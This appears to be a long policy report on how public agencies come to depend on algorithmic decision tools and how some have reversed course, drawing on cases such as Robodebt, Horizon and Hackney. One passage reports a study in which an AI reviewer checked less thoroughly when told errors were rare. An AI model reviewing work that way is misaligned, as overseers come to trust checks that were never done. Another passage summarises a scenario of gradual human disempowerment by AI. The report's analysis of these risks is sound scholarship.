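The most direct test is to plant errors. A council could take drafts it knows are sound, insert mistakes such as a wrong wall height or a missing tree order, and count how many its officers find. If they found 40 out of 50, the council could be fairly confident that they catch about 70 to 90 percent of errors like these. By comparison, officers who changed 30 percent of drafts at random would catch about 15 of the 50.

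The council would also have to count the sound drafts that officers changed without good reason, because an officer who rejects every draft will catch every error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measures both failures, missing errors and rejecting sound work, using AI-written plans with and without mistakes. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, and somebody has to remove them before a decision reaches an applicant. Using closed cases would avoid the risk of a planted error affecting an applicant, though officers might behave differently if they knew it was a test.

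An agency can measure how much the software's draft influences decisions by having one officer decide a case with the draft and another decide the same case without it. If officers match the software's recommendation in 95 percent of cases when they see it and in 70 percent when they don't, the draft is changing a large share of decisions. Senior planners can then review the cases where the two officers disagreed, without knowing which officer saw the draft, to judge whether the changes are improvements. Two officers will sometimes disagree even without the draft, so the agency also needs to have pairs of officers decide some cases without it to measure how often that happens.

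Time per case is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a slow reviewer may be distracted rather than careful. A very fast one, though, can't have checked much. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in drafts and had an AI model review them, limiting how many figures it could look up. The model caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. It also checked less when it was told that the error rate was 3 percent instead of the true 30. Human officers may behave differently, but they too have little reason to look hard for errors if their managers keep telling them how accurate the software is.

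Sometimes the time spent on checking is too short for a full review. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses about the water industry, experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. Checking a sample may be adequate for grouping comments into themes, but it would not be if each response were somebody's application for home care.

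## How does a public body become unable to do without the system?

Public bodies seldom decide to depend on software. An office adopts a tool, stops filling vacancies, promises faster decisions and no longer trains anyone in the old method. If a court or minister later wants to remove the tool, the office can still legally return to the old method, but too few people remain to do the work. The dependency therefore results mostly from what managers and lawmakers do around the software.

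The evidence on how this dependency develops is uneven. Staff losses and laws written around a tool are well documented. The evidence that people lose their skills comes mainly from other professions, and hardly anyone has studied what happens when an office's staff forget why its old rules existed.

### Staffing an office around its software

Suppose a planning office decides 10,000 cases a year, and each takes an officer 8 hours. That is 80,000 hours of work. If an officer works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs 50 officers.

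A tool then cuts the time per case by 58 percent, the figure from the PlanAssist pilots, to about 3.4 hours. The same cases now take 33,600 hours, the work of 21 officers, and over several years the council lets the other 29 posts lapse.

If the council has to withdraw the tool, each case takes 8 hours again. The 21 officers can decide 4,200 cases a year, and the other 5,800 join the backlog.

Rehiring would not fix this quickly. Even if 29 fully trained recruits arrived after a year, the resulting staff of 50 could only keep up with new applications. Clearing the 5,800 waiting cases would take another 46,400 hours, a year's work for 29 more people. Five extra officers would need almost six years.

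The office could protect itself by keeping more officers than it needs while the tool works:

| Officers kept | Cases decided per year without the tool | Added to the backlog each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 35 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| 21 | 4,200 | 5,800 |

Keeping 35 officers means paying 14 whom the office doesn't need on an ordinary day, and the council may have bought the tool to save those salaries. Cutting the posts can be sensible in any single year, because the tool will probably still be there the next year.

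The example is harsher than reality in some ways. A real council would get some warning, look at simple cases less closely and hire temporary planners. But if every council in England lost the same tool at once, they would compete for the same temporary planners. An office that had used the saved time to examine difficult applications, instead of cutting posts, would have little trouble going back to working without the tool.

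### An American agency that lost its staff first

Staff can also leave before the software takes over their work. The General Services Administration (GSA) manages the US government's buildings and much of its purchasing. GSA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* says the inspector general noted that the agency lost 42 percent of its workforce in fiscal year 2025, before it had effective plans to reorganise. Oversight weakened, and the agency lost critical skills and institutional knowledge.

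*Federal Real Property* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the part of GSA that runs federal buildings had cut its staff by 45 percent without first doing strategic workforce planning. One client agency had to delay getting rid of space it didn't need because fewer cost estimators were left to supply the figures.

In a June 2026 playbook for the whole federal government, GSA told agencies that they "must now tackle the workload challenge associated with decreased resources" and that they should do so by dropping requirements, simplifying work and automating it. MeriTalk's *GSA Unveils Elimination, Optimization, and Automation Handbook* reports that more than 434,000 people had left federal jobs since January 2025, a count that does not subtract new hires.

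GSA was already automating before the cuts, and has deployed more than 190 automations since 2019, according to ExecutiveGov. Software that once freed staff for other work now also has to do work left by departed employees. The agency's plan puts the share of its operational processes automated effectively at 49 percent in 2025, with a target of 70 percent for 2027.

GSA aims to free a million hours of work over two fiscal years. In June its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, attributed about 400,000 hours to automation and another 500,000 to tasks that employees had proposed dropping or simplifying, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). These are the agency's own estimates, and they are loose. In April Lynch had described a similar 400,000 hours as only "identified", according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks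 ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). He also said that the smaller workforce had not slowed the agency down. The audit office released its report on the delayed projects the same day.

Even taken at face value, the savings don't come close to replacing the people who left. A million hours is what 625 people work in a year, at 1,600 hours each. GSA's procurement arm alone now wants to hire 1,000 people (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). Current and former officials say the buildings service also needs significant hiring to recover (Heckman, 2026, *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce*).

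GSA is therefore weak evidence that dependency is permanent, since an agency that can recruit on this scale can still rebuild its workforce. How well it can rebuild is less clear. Entry-level recruits restore the lost staff hours, but they can't soon replace an estimator who has priced federal buildings for twenty years. Rebuilding might also be harder for an agency that decides benefit claims than for GSA, which deals mostly with buildings and contracts, because claimants can't wait while the agency trains new staff.

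### English planning offices with empty desks

English councils were short of planners long before PlanAssist. MHCLG's *Local Authority Planning Capacity and Capability Survey 2025* found that 79 percent of planning authorities had difficulty recruiting and 93 percent had skills gaps, particularly in digital planning, ecology and the financial side of development.

The next survey, MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026), published in November, reports that the average department has grown and that keeping staff has become somewhat easier. But recruitment remains difficult in much of the country, and councils still struggle to fill specialist and senior roles.

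Other groups report worse staffing problems. Eichler's *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union* (2026) reports that the public service union UNISON found one in ten council planning posts vacant. Home Builders Federation's *Planning on Empty* (2026) describes widespread shortages and costly agency staff. The federation's estimate of the shortfall in England and Wales rose from 2,200 officers in January 2025 to 2,660 in research reported in September 2026, according to London Loves Business' *Why do London planning applications take so much longer*. The union wants more jobs and the builders want faster permissions, so neither is neutral. Their numbers can still be consistent with the ministry's, because departments may have grown more slowly than their workload.

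This shows how a council could come to depend on PlanAssist without dismissing anyone. It would only have to stop advertising a planning post that has stood empty for a year. That post would not appear in any count of jobs lost to AI, and the council might not think of this as a decision. None of the evidence shows that software has replaced planners, and PlanAssist is too new to have done so.

The shortage is also worst among senior planners. London Loves Business reports that in a Royal Town Planning Institute survey, 97 percent of authorities had trouble recruiting principal planners and team leaders, while graduate posts were the easiest to fill. Only 65 of 337 authorities took part, but the pattern matches the ministry's finding about senior roles. Experienced planners are best able to spot a bad PlanAssist draft, and a council would need them to decide cases if the tool disappeared.

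PlanAssist could make skilled planners even scarcer. Junior planners usually learn on small applications such as loft conversions, which the tool handles. There are no data yet on whether a graduate who spends two years approving its drafts will be able to judge an application for a block of flats without one.

### Skills that fade without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, since something has already gone wrong. But the operator has had less practice than before, because the machine usually does the work.

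Bainbridge distinguished physical skill, which deteriorates without use, from knowledge of how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand. Their successors will lack that experience, so an automated system may seem safe while the first generation is still at work. Allegheny County's hotline staff, who caught some of the faulty child-welfare scores, belonged to such a first generation.

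The most reliable systems can be the hardest to do without. If the operator has to intervene only once in ten years, the organisation has to pay for a great deal of training that it will almost never use.

Measurements of skill loss are rare. The best-known recent one comes from four Polish colonoscopy clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The difference is 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1.6 to 10.5.

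The study did not assign doctors at random to work with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics did many more colonoscopies in the second period, for example, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less watchful after getting used to the AI's prompts, in which case they might recover quickly.

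The study is at best suggestive evidence about officials. A doctor has to notice a small shape in a moving image within seconds, while a planning officer can study a drawing for an hour and look up the policy, which should make the officer's skill more durable. But officials rarely learn that a refusal was a mistake unless the applicant appeals, and this lack of feedback should make their skill less durable. There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of people who decide planning, benefit or parole cases. One would be easy to run in the PlanAssist pilots by giving officers a few applications without the tool every six months and having senior planners mark the results.

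### Deadlines set to the software's pace

Once an office works faster, people begin to expect the new speed. England's government wants householder planning decisions in four weeks instead of eight, and a council with 21 officers and no tool could not meet that deadline.

Planning deadlines are more flexible than they appear, though. In the first quarter of 2026, councils decided 91 percent of major applications "on time", but only 19 percent within the statutory 13 weeks, according to London Loves Business. In the other on-time cases, the applicant had agreed to a later date. A council that lost its software could legally ask for more of these extensions, although this would annoy builders. A woman who can't wash without help would find it much harder to agree to a delay.

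An agency doesn't always need to maintain a higher caseload. Robodebt's caseload grew far beyond what a human office could have handled, but the extra cases came from skipping the checks. An agency that restored the checks would have had no reason to keep the extra volume.

### Contracts and data formats

Vendor lock-in is hard to document, but the conditions for it exist in Washington, where GSA's OneGov programme has negotiated discounts with twenty leading technology firms. More than 120 orders have made AI services available to almost 3.4 million government users, according to Nextgov/FCW. Some of the deals were relatively short, and Lynch told the April conference covered by Washington Technology that GSA hopes to make them longer-term. A supplier can afford to discount the first year if it expects the customer's staff to build their routines around its product.

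That is a reason to watch renewal prices, but it doesn't prove that any agency is unable to leave. The programme includes direct competitors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and an agency that only uses a chatbot to summarise documents could switch suppliers fairly easily. Leaving is much harder when the supplier has encoded the agency's own rules in software, as the company behind Arkansas's home care system did.

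Data standards can make a council less dependent on one supplier, because records in a public format can be handed to another supplier or to the council's own staff. Regulations in force since 7 May 2026 make data standards mandatory for English local plans, according to MHCLG's *Chief Planner Newsletter June 2026* (2026). Landlord Knowledge reports that the proposed standard for planning applications would make it easier to move information between systems and to use AI tools. That standard might still increase dependence on software in general if applicants stop supplying anything that doesn't fit a field on the form.

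### Laws that need a score

Some statutes make the software's output a legal condition, as Louisiana's does for parole. If the state stopped using TIGER without approving a replacement, nobody could get a low-risk rating, and the parole board would presumably have to keep everyone who needs one in prison. Unless the legislature changed the law first, withdrawing the tool would do the opposite of what most of its critics want.

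Australia's home care rules work similarly. If the government withdrew the algorithm, assessors would still have to place each person in one of the eight funding levels, using boundaries that experts drew for a computer.

This part of the trap is the best documented, because anyone can read the statutes. It may also be the easiest to undo, since a legislature can repeal a clause with one vote but can't restore an experienced workforce that way. Passing the repeal is still difficult, as the Australian senators who want to restore the assessors' override have found.

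### Rules whose reasons nobody remembers

An office that wants to return to its old procedure has to know what the procedure was and why each step existed. The software may be a poor record of both, as was the case with the Dutch tax and benefit systems, which had been patched many times.

GSA may be running a similar risk. Its playbook encourages agencies to drop requirements that waste time, and ExecutiveGov reports that GSA has eliminated more than 115,000 hours of yearly work this way. Many of those requirements were surely pointless. But when a large part of the workforce has left, the people who remembered why a form needed a second signature may have left too, and a newcomer can't tell whether a check prevents a rare fraud or does nothing.

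This part of the argument has the least support. The inspector general's finding shows that GSA lost institutional knowledge, but not that the loss would keep it from returning to an older way of working. A determined office can also write new rules, as agencies do whenever a new programme starts.

### Why each step makes the next one likelier

Social scientists call this kind of process path dependence, meaning that early choices affect how difficult later choices are. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled it formally in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

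Take an adopter who prefers B. Suppose A is worth a to her and B is worth b, with b larger, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds s to its value. If n_A people have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, she compares a + s·n_A with b + s·n_B. She picks A, against her own taste, once

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

If b is 10, a is 6 and s is 0.5, even those who prefer B choose A once A leads by more than 8 adopters. From then on, the lead can only grow. Which technology reaches such a lead first may depend on who happened to arrive early, and it need not be the better one.

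Councils could behave like Arthur's adopters. As more of them use PlanAssist, more temporary planners will know it, more training courses will be designed around it and more applicants will prepare their drawings for it. A council that would rather have people assess its applications might eventually adopt PlanAssist because its neighbours have.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that government is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. A firm with a bad system may lose customers to a rival, but residents can't take their planning application to another council. Politicians often leave office before the drawbacks of a decision appear. Constitutions and statutes are also deliberately hard to change, which protects bad arrangements along with good ones.

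Dedyaev applies Pierson's idea to welfare software and explains why systems tend to move in one direction. An agency can count the money it recovers or the violations it detects and put the total in next year's budget request. It can't easily count the evictions it prevented by helping families in time. Budget pressure therefore pushes a system towards enforcement, and it takes a court, a legislature or a scandal to push it back. Dedyaev calls this an institutional ratchet. Los Angeles County's homelessness programme, one of the study's six cases, partly escapes it because it was designed so that the state bears the cost of errors, and because its operators submitted it to an independent experiment.

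Some economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that people stay locked into a clearly inferior technology for long, because somebody can make money by helping them switch. This argument applies only partly to government. A rival company has a strong incentive to replace PlanAssist with its own product, but nobody earns much by persuading a council to go back to 50 officers.

### Could dependence become permanent?

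The strongest version of the worry concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. They reason that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of the work, a government needs its people less, and their votes and protests have less influence.

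The same happens in the economy and in culture, and the changes reinforce one another. For instance, a company that owns productive AI can spend the money it earns on weakening the rules that govern AI. Each country also fears that holding back will leave it behind. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently, because they would no longer have the means to regain it.

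Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses imperial China as a model for a similar process inside the administration. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. He and his successors could not read every petition from the provinces, so a new body of secretaries read them and attached a proposed reply to each. Only the emperor could approve a reply, which he did in red ink. In practice the proposals became the decisions, because an emperor who rejected one had to work through the matter from scratch.

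Niu sees the same temptation in any office where software writes the drafts. Checking a good-looking draft means redoing the work the tool was supposed to save. An official who wrongly overrules the draft also takes the blame alone, while one who follows it can blame the system. The Ming story also shows a risk in reversion. The emperor got rid of his chief minister without replacing the minister's capacity to handle paperwork, and the workload soon led to another intermediary.

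Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024. Those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. This could be because smoothly run bureaucracies absorb their mistakes before the public hears of them, or because capable governments make fewer mistakes. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Niu offers the comparison only as a test of plausibility.

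*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, by Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), is less one-sided. It starts from the premise that free societies depend on a balance between the power of the state and the power of everyone else. Very capable AI could upset that balance by giving officials too much control, or by leaving the state too weak to govern people and firms that have their own AI. Dependence on software is therefore one danger among several, and refusing to use AI could also weaken a government.

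Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the most useful reply to the strong thesis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. If they are right, governments have time to notice that they are becoming dependent on these systems and to reform their institutions.

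The record of public administration mostly supports their claim that adoption is slow. PlanAssist saves time in theory, yet councils are still adopting it a few at a time, and Pennsylvania took a decade to give judges a risk score that they then ignored. Their argument does less to settle whether adoption can be reversed. Returning to the old process can also be slow, because it too depends on organisational changes to staff numbers, contracts and statutes.

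The main question is whether people outside the agency can still force a change. In Michigan, Arkansas and the Netherlands, lawyers, journalists and judges did so, and none of them depended on the agency's software. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that courts and newspapers may come to rely on AI too. That is possible, but it is a forecast. In the cases so far, public bodies found it expensive to change course, but their societies could still make them do it.

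Leaders of AI companies disagree about how far delegation should go. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is hard to draw in public administration, because assessing one person's need for home care is a task, but a program that assesses everyone's need carries out a large part of a country's care policy.

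## Have governments managed to return to human decisions?

Governments have switched off many algorithmic decision systems, and in several cases people went back to making the decisions themselves. England replaced its computed exam grades with teachers' grades in four days. Delegating decisions to algorithms is therefore not always irreversible.

Returning to human decisions is harder when the software also holds an organisation's records and handles its daily transactions. The British Post Office still runs the accounting system behind its wrongful prosecutions, and a London council that lost the use of its computers in a cyberattack took years to recover.

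Governments that drop an algorithm don't always return its decisions to people. Arkansas replaced its home care formula with a different assessment system. A count of cancelled systems therefore overstates how often people took the decisions back.

### Counting cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly in 2020.

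Only 31 of the 61 systems had been in real use. Another 12 ended during development or after a pilot. The other 18, many of them for facial recognition, were banned before they were used, so there was no earlier use to reverse.

Most cancellations had several causes. Agencies' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of them, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, so outsiders often had to intervene.

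The list can't show how often governments reverted to human decisions, because hardly any of them kept a register of the systems they were running. It misses systems that agencies retired quietly. It also leaves out every system that an agency wanted to drop and couldn't, so it can make reverting look easier than it is.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, including ones that failed. Of these, 24 had succeeded in at least one place. The cases were chosen for variety and good documentation, and some concerned chatbots or social media, so the 60 percent isn't a general success rate. Organisations dropped standalone products much more easily than algorithms on which other procedures depended. When American courts struck down formulas for allocating care, officials scrambled to train human assessors.

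Court cases also took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care the state had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Most organisations that stopped using an algorithm left its past decisions alone. For example, Oregon dropped a child-welfare screening tool but apparently did not reopen the cases the tool had helped to close.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems, 77 of them already deployed. The other 96 percent of entries can't be counted as surviving systems, because the database also includes incidents such as scams, where there may be no system to abandon.

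Their small survey of practitioners suggests that such databases tend to miss projects dropped for practical reasons. Most of the 12 abandoned projects in the survey ended before deployment, usually because of technical problems, money or changed priorities. In the public database, a lack of resources contributed to only 4 of the 91 cases, while ethical concerns contributed to 81. Scandals are more likely to make the news than projects that run out of usable data. Respondents also described five systems that they thought their organisations should have dropped but didn't.

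### Four days with computed grades

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Because the estimates were generous, Ofqual used an algorithm to keep results close to those of earlier years. In larger classes, the algorithm kept the teachers' ranking but based the spread of grades mainly on the school's past results. A brilliant pupil was therefore unlikely to get a top grade at a school that had never had one.

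Pupils received their A-level grades, which decide university places, on 13 August. Almost 40 percent of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed, and pupils protested in the streets. On 17 August the government dropped the algorithm and let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Johnson and colleagues count this among the few cases in which an institution reissued past decisions in bulk.

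The reversal was so quick because Ofqual already had teachers' grades, which it had collected along with the rankings the algorithm needed from every teacher. If it had computed the results from old exam data alone, schools would have had to grade every student during the summer holidays.

When England went back to teachers' judgement for A-level grades, the grades rose sharply. About 25 percent were an A or A* in 2019. The algorithm would have raised that to 28 percent, but the teachers' grades raised it to 38 percent, and pupils can hardly have improved that much in a year. Some university courses then had more qualified applicants than places, and some universities asked students to wait a year.

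### A model that never left its pilot

Amsterdam's reversal was easier still. The city had built a machine-learning model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and had tried hard to avoid another childcare benefit scandal. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reported on the project in 2025.

The first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and in tests this largely removed the difference. But in a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project after spending about €500,000.

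Caseworkers continued screening applications as before. The pilot lasted only a few months, which was too short for them to lose the skill or for the city to cut their posts. The result shows only that the city had no good reason to replace the caseworkers with the model, not that the caseworkers were fair.

### Indiana's way back led to a hybrid

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise how people applied for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Applicants had previously dealt with a caseworker in a county office. Under the new system they applied online or through a call centre, and whichever worker was free took the next task. State employees still made the final decisions, but about 1,500 of their colleagues moved to a private contractor.

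In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how a missing signature or lost document could lead to a denial for "failure to cooperate". No single worker knew the case well enough to notice the mistake.

The state cancelled the contract in October 2009, when the system covered 59 of its 92 counties, and moved to a hybrid. Caseworkers returned to local offices and met applicants face to face again, but the call centres, online forms, scanned documents and IBM's main subcontractor stayed. The other 33 counties had never switched, which gave the state a working model of the old method that few others would have.

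Ending the contract was harder than changing how the work was done. Redden and colleagues report that its terms tied the state to the deal even though the system didn't work as promised. Indiana and IBM sued each other. In 2012 a judge awarded IBM $52 million, but higher courts found that the company had broken the contract, and it ended up owing the state $78 million. Indiana's supreme court largely upheld that award in 2019, ten years after the cancellation.

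### Robodebt stopped quickly and took years to repair

Australia's government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise welfare debts from averaged income alone. Officials would again need proof of what a person had earned. The agency had worked that way before, so it didn't have to invent a procedure or recruit thousands of people.

The government faced no technical barrier to doing this when the tribunal rulings began in 2017, so the fact that the scheme lasted four years is poor evidence of a dependency trap.

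The government took much longer to repay people than to stop the practice. It promised refunds in May 2020 and began paying them in July, but it agreed to the second class action settlement only in September 2025, almost six years after ending the practice. A government can stop using a rule with one decision, but to undo the results it has to find hundreds of thousands of people and work out what each of them lost.

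The return to human checks was also partial. At the end of 2020, Australia began filling in people's income reports with payroll data from their employers. This data partly replaces income averaging, which worked badly. Michigan made a similar change when it stopped automated fraud findings. According to Redden and colleagues, a 2017 law required people to assess fraud, but the unemployment agency kept the MiDAS software for its other work.

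### The Post Office still runs Horizon

British post offices use Horizon, a sales and accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplies under a contract from 1999. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches, and more than 900 people who ran them were wrongly prosecuted, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*.

In 2021 the Post Office began to build its own replacement, New Branch IT (NBIT). Computer Weekly's *Post Office brings in new IT chief* reported that the forecast cost had risen from £180 million to £1.1 billion and that the completion date had slipped from 2025 to 2030. The Post Office dropped NBIT soon after a new turnaround plan in November 2024 and decided to buy software instead.

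In the meantime, the Post Office has kept paying for Horizon. An extension to March 2026 was worth up to £63 million, a third of it for upgrades to ageing technology, according to the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025). In November 2025 it published notice of another extension, to March 2027, for £41 million, bringing the contract's total value to £2.479 billion, almost three times the original £846.7 million. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reported that Fujitsu would continue only if convinced there was a viable plan to replace the system.

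In both notices the Post Office argued that it could not change supplier. Horizon combines five systems, including those for banking, government services and mail, and its code uses outdated versions of programming languages. No product on the market would do everything Horizon does without significant development.

These reasons are plausible, but the Post Office also had a legal motive to stress them, since it had to justify extending a contract without competition. Its "cannot" turned out to mean only that it could not change supplier by the following March. When it published the second notice, it was already looking for another company to run Horizon, and in 2026 it signed a contract with the consultancy Accenture to do so. Fujitsu will remain until they agree an exit date.

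Work on the new counter system has also moved slowly. In June 2026 the Post Office delayed signing the contract for the third time, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). It signed the £141 million contract with OneView Commerce (2026) in August. In *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office promised to introduce the system in phases, but the detailed timetable was still to come.

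Even if all of this succeeds, the Post Office will have replaced one piece of software with another. Returning to paper accounts in more than 11,500 branches is hardly realistic. But people could take back the decision whether to treat Horizon's figures as proof of theft. The Post Office still uses Horizon, but it stopped bringing prosecutions based on those figures about a decade ago, and the extension it signed in November 2024 ended Fujitsu's duty to support prosecutions and other litigation.

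The mistaken trust cost far more than the extensions. The redress schemes had paid about £1.731 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### Hackney loses its computers overnight

In October 2020 hackers broke into the systems of Hackney, a London borough council. They encrypted 440,000 files and affected at least 280,000 people, according to *London Borough of Hackney reprimanded following cyber-attack* (2024) by the ICO, the data protection regulator.

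The attack comes close to a natural experiment, in which one thing changes suddenly without anybody planning a study. Hackney's officials lost their systems and much of their data, but kept their jobs, their legal powers and their knowledge of the rules. The council hadn't cut staff because it expected software to do their work.

Some work continued on paper. Hackney Citizen's *Cyber attack recovery effort cost Hackney Council over £12m last year* (2022) quotes a director who had seen "piles and piles of A4 paper" on desks, with repair jobs that somebody still had to enter into a computer. Paper works fairly well for repairs, because a plumber needs little more than an address and a description of the leak.

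Hackney council did not manage to return benefits to human decisions after its cyber attack, because an official can't work out a housing benefit payment without the person's rent, income and earlier payments. Hackney Citizen's *Cyber attack has delayed payments to people self-isolating, report reveals* describes how the council struggled to process new claims and changes of circumstances, and had to estimate how much council tax it had collected. More than a year after the attack, social services still lacked some of the functions they needed, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall ‘still working to recover data’*. The Local Government Association reports that the council was still recovering after two years and had permanently lost some data.

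Residents bore some of the consequences. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)* (2021) records that one woman received too little benefit for about a year, which caused her severe financial hardship. The council agreed to pay her £250 on top of what it owed. A man who waited a year for the council to revise his claims got £200, although the Ombudsman accepted that the delay was largely outside the council's control (*London Borough of Hackney (21 006 884)*, 2022).

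Officials used their judgement to limit the damage. Minutes from Hackney Council show that the housing service prioritised the households the delay hurt most, such as those close to getting a home. But a later review, the Local Government Association's *LGA Corporate Peer Challenge*, found unresolved problems and called for a clear timetable to fix them.

A planned reversion would probably be easier than the one the attack forced on Hackney. A council that chose to withdraw a system would have time to copy the records and print the forms first, and it wouldn't normally schedule the withdrawal during a pandemic. But Hackney still had its staff, whereas an office that had shrunk from 50 planners to 21, as in the earlier example, would face the backlog with fewer than half the people.

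Redden and colleagues report that Hackney council also decided in 2019, a year before the attack, not to pursue its Early Help Profiling System, a predictive tool meant to identify families who might need support. The tool would have added a warning to social workers' files, while the systems that failed in 2020 held the files themselves.

### Why some reversals were easier

| | Time in use | Could people still decide? | Substitute | Who bore the cost of the change |
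|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | 4 days | Yes, teachers had just done so | Ready | Universities and students who had to wait |
| Amsterdam's model | A pilot of a few months | Yes | Existing screening | The city |
| Indiana's contract | 2 years | Partly, since many staff had moved | Old method in 33 counties | Applicants, the state and eventually IBM |
| Robodebt | About 4 years | Yes, for far fewer cases | Proof of actual earnings | People awaiting refunds, and taxpayers |
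| Horizon | 27 years so far | Not across the whole network | Still in development | The Post Office and taxpayers |
| Hackney's systems | Years | Yes, but without the records | Paper | Residents and the council |

How long a system has been in use matters less than one might expect. Australia had averaged incomes for four years and stopped in a day, while Indiana needed a new way of working after only two years. Long use probably does harm mainly by giving an organisation time to lose its staff and connect other systems to the first one, as the Post Office did.

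Having a substitute seems to matter most. The change took days or months where one existed, but where none did, as with Horizon, even a national scandal and a public inquiry didn't get the software removed. Six cases chosen because people wrote about them can't prove this, but it fits what Johnson and colleagues found about embedded algorithms. None of the six involves the hardest situation, in which a learned model has made most of the decisions for a generation and nobody who made them by hand remains.

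The last column complicates the idea of a dependency trap, which depends on what the institution can bear. Hackney could bear its benefits backlog partly because claimants went without money in the meantime. An agency may therefore call a return to human decisions affordable when the burden falls on the people it serves, or reject one as too expensive while the errors of the system it keeps harm those people.

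People went back to making the whole decision in only two cases, the exam grades and the Amsterdam model. Indiana put caseworkers back into a process that remained largely computerised, and the Post Office is buying another system. In Australia and Michigan, people took back only the step of deciding whether somebody owed money or had committed fraud. Automating that step had caused most of the harm, and officials could take it back without giving up the computers that handled the rest.

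## Why is a model that keeps changing harder to audit?

To check a public decision, an auditor needs the rule that produced it, the facts it was based on, and evidence of how similar cases turn out. A model that keeps adjusting itself makes all three harder to obtain. Its rule may have changed since the decision, its data come partly from its own earlier decisions, and the outcomes that would expose a mistake may never happen.

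Few public bodies seem to use a model that keeps changing. Most of the systems in the earlier sections applied the same rule for years. But agencies refit their models from time to time on records that the previous version shaped, which causes the same trouble more slowly. Language models add to the difficulty because suppliers replace them often, and the reasons a model generates for its output may not be the real ones.

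### A rule that no longer exists

The imaginary version of Japan's care program refits itself every month. In March it estimates that the 82-year-old woman needs 34 minutes of care a day, just enough for care level 1. Her daughter complains that this is too little. When an auditor enters the same answers in June, the refitted program returns 30 minutes, which is below level 1. The auditor can't tell whether the March program produced 34 or a clerk typed something wrong.

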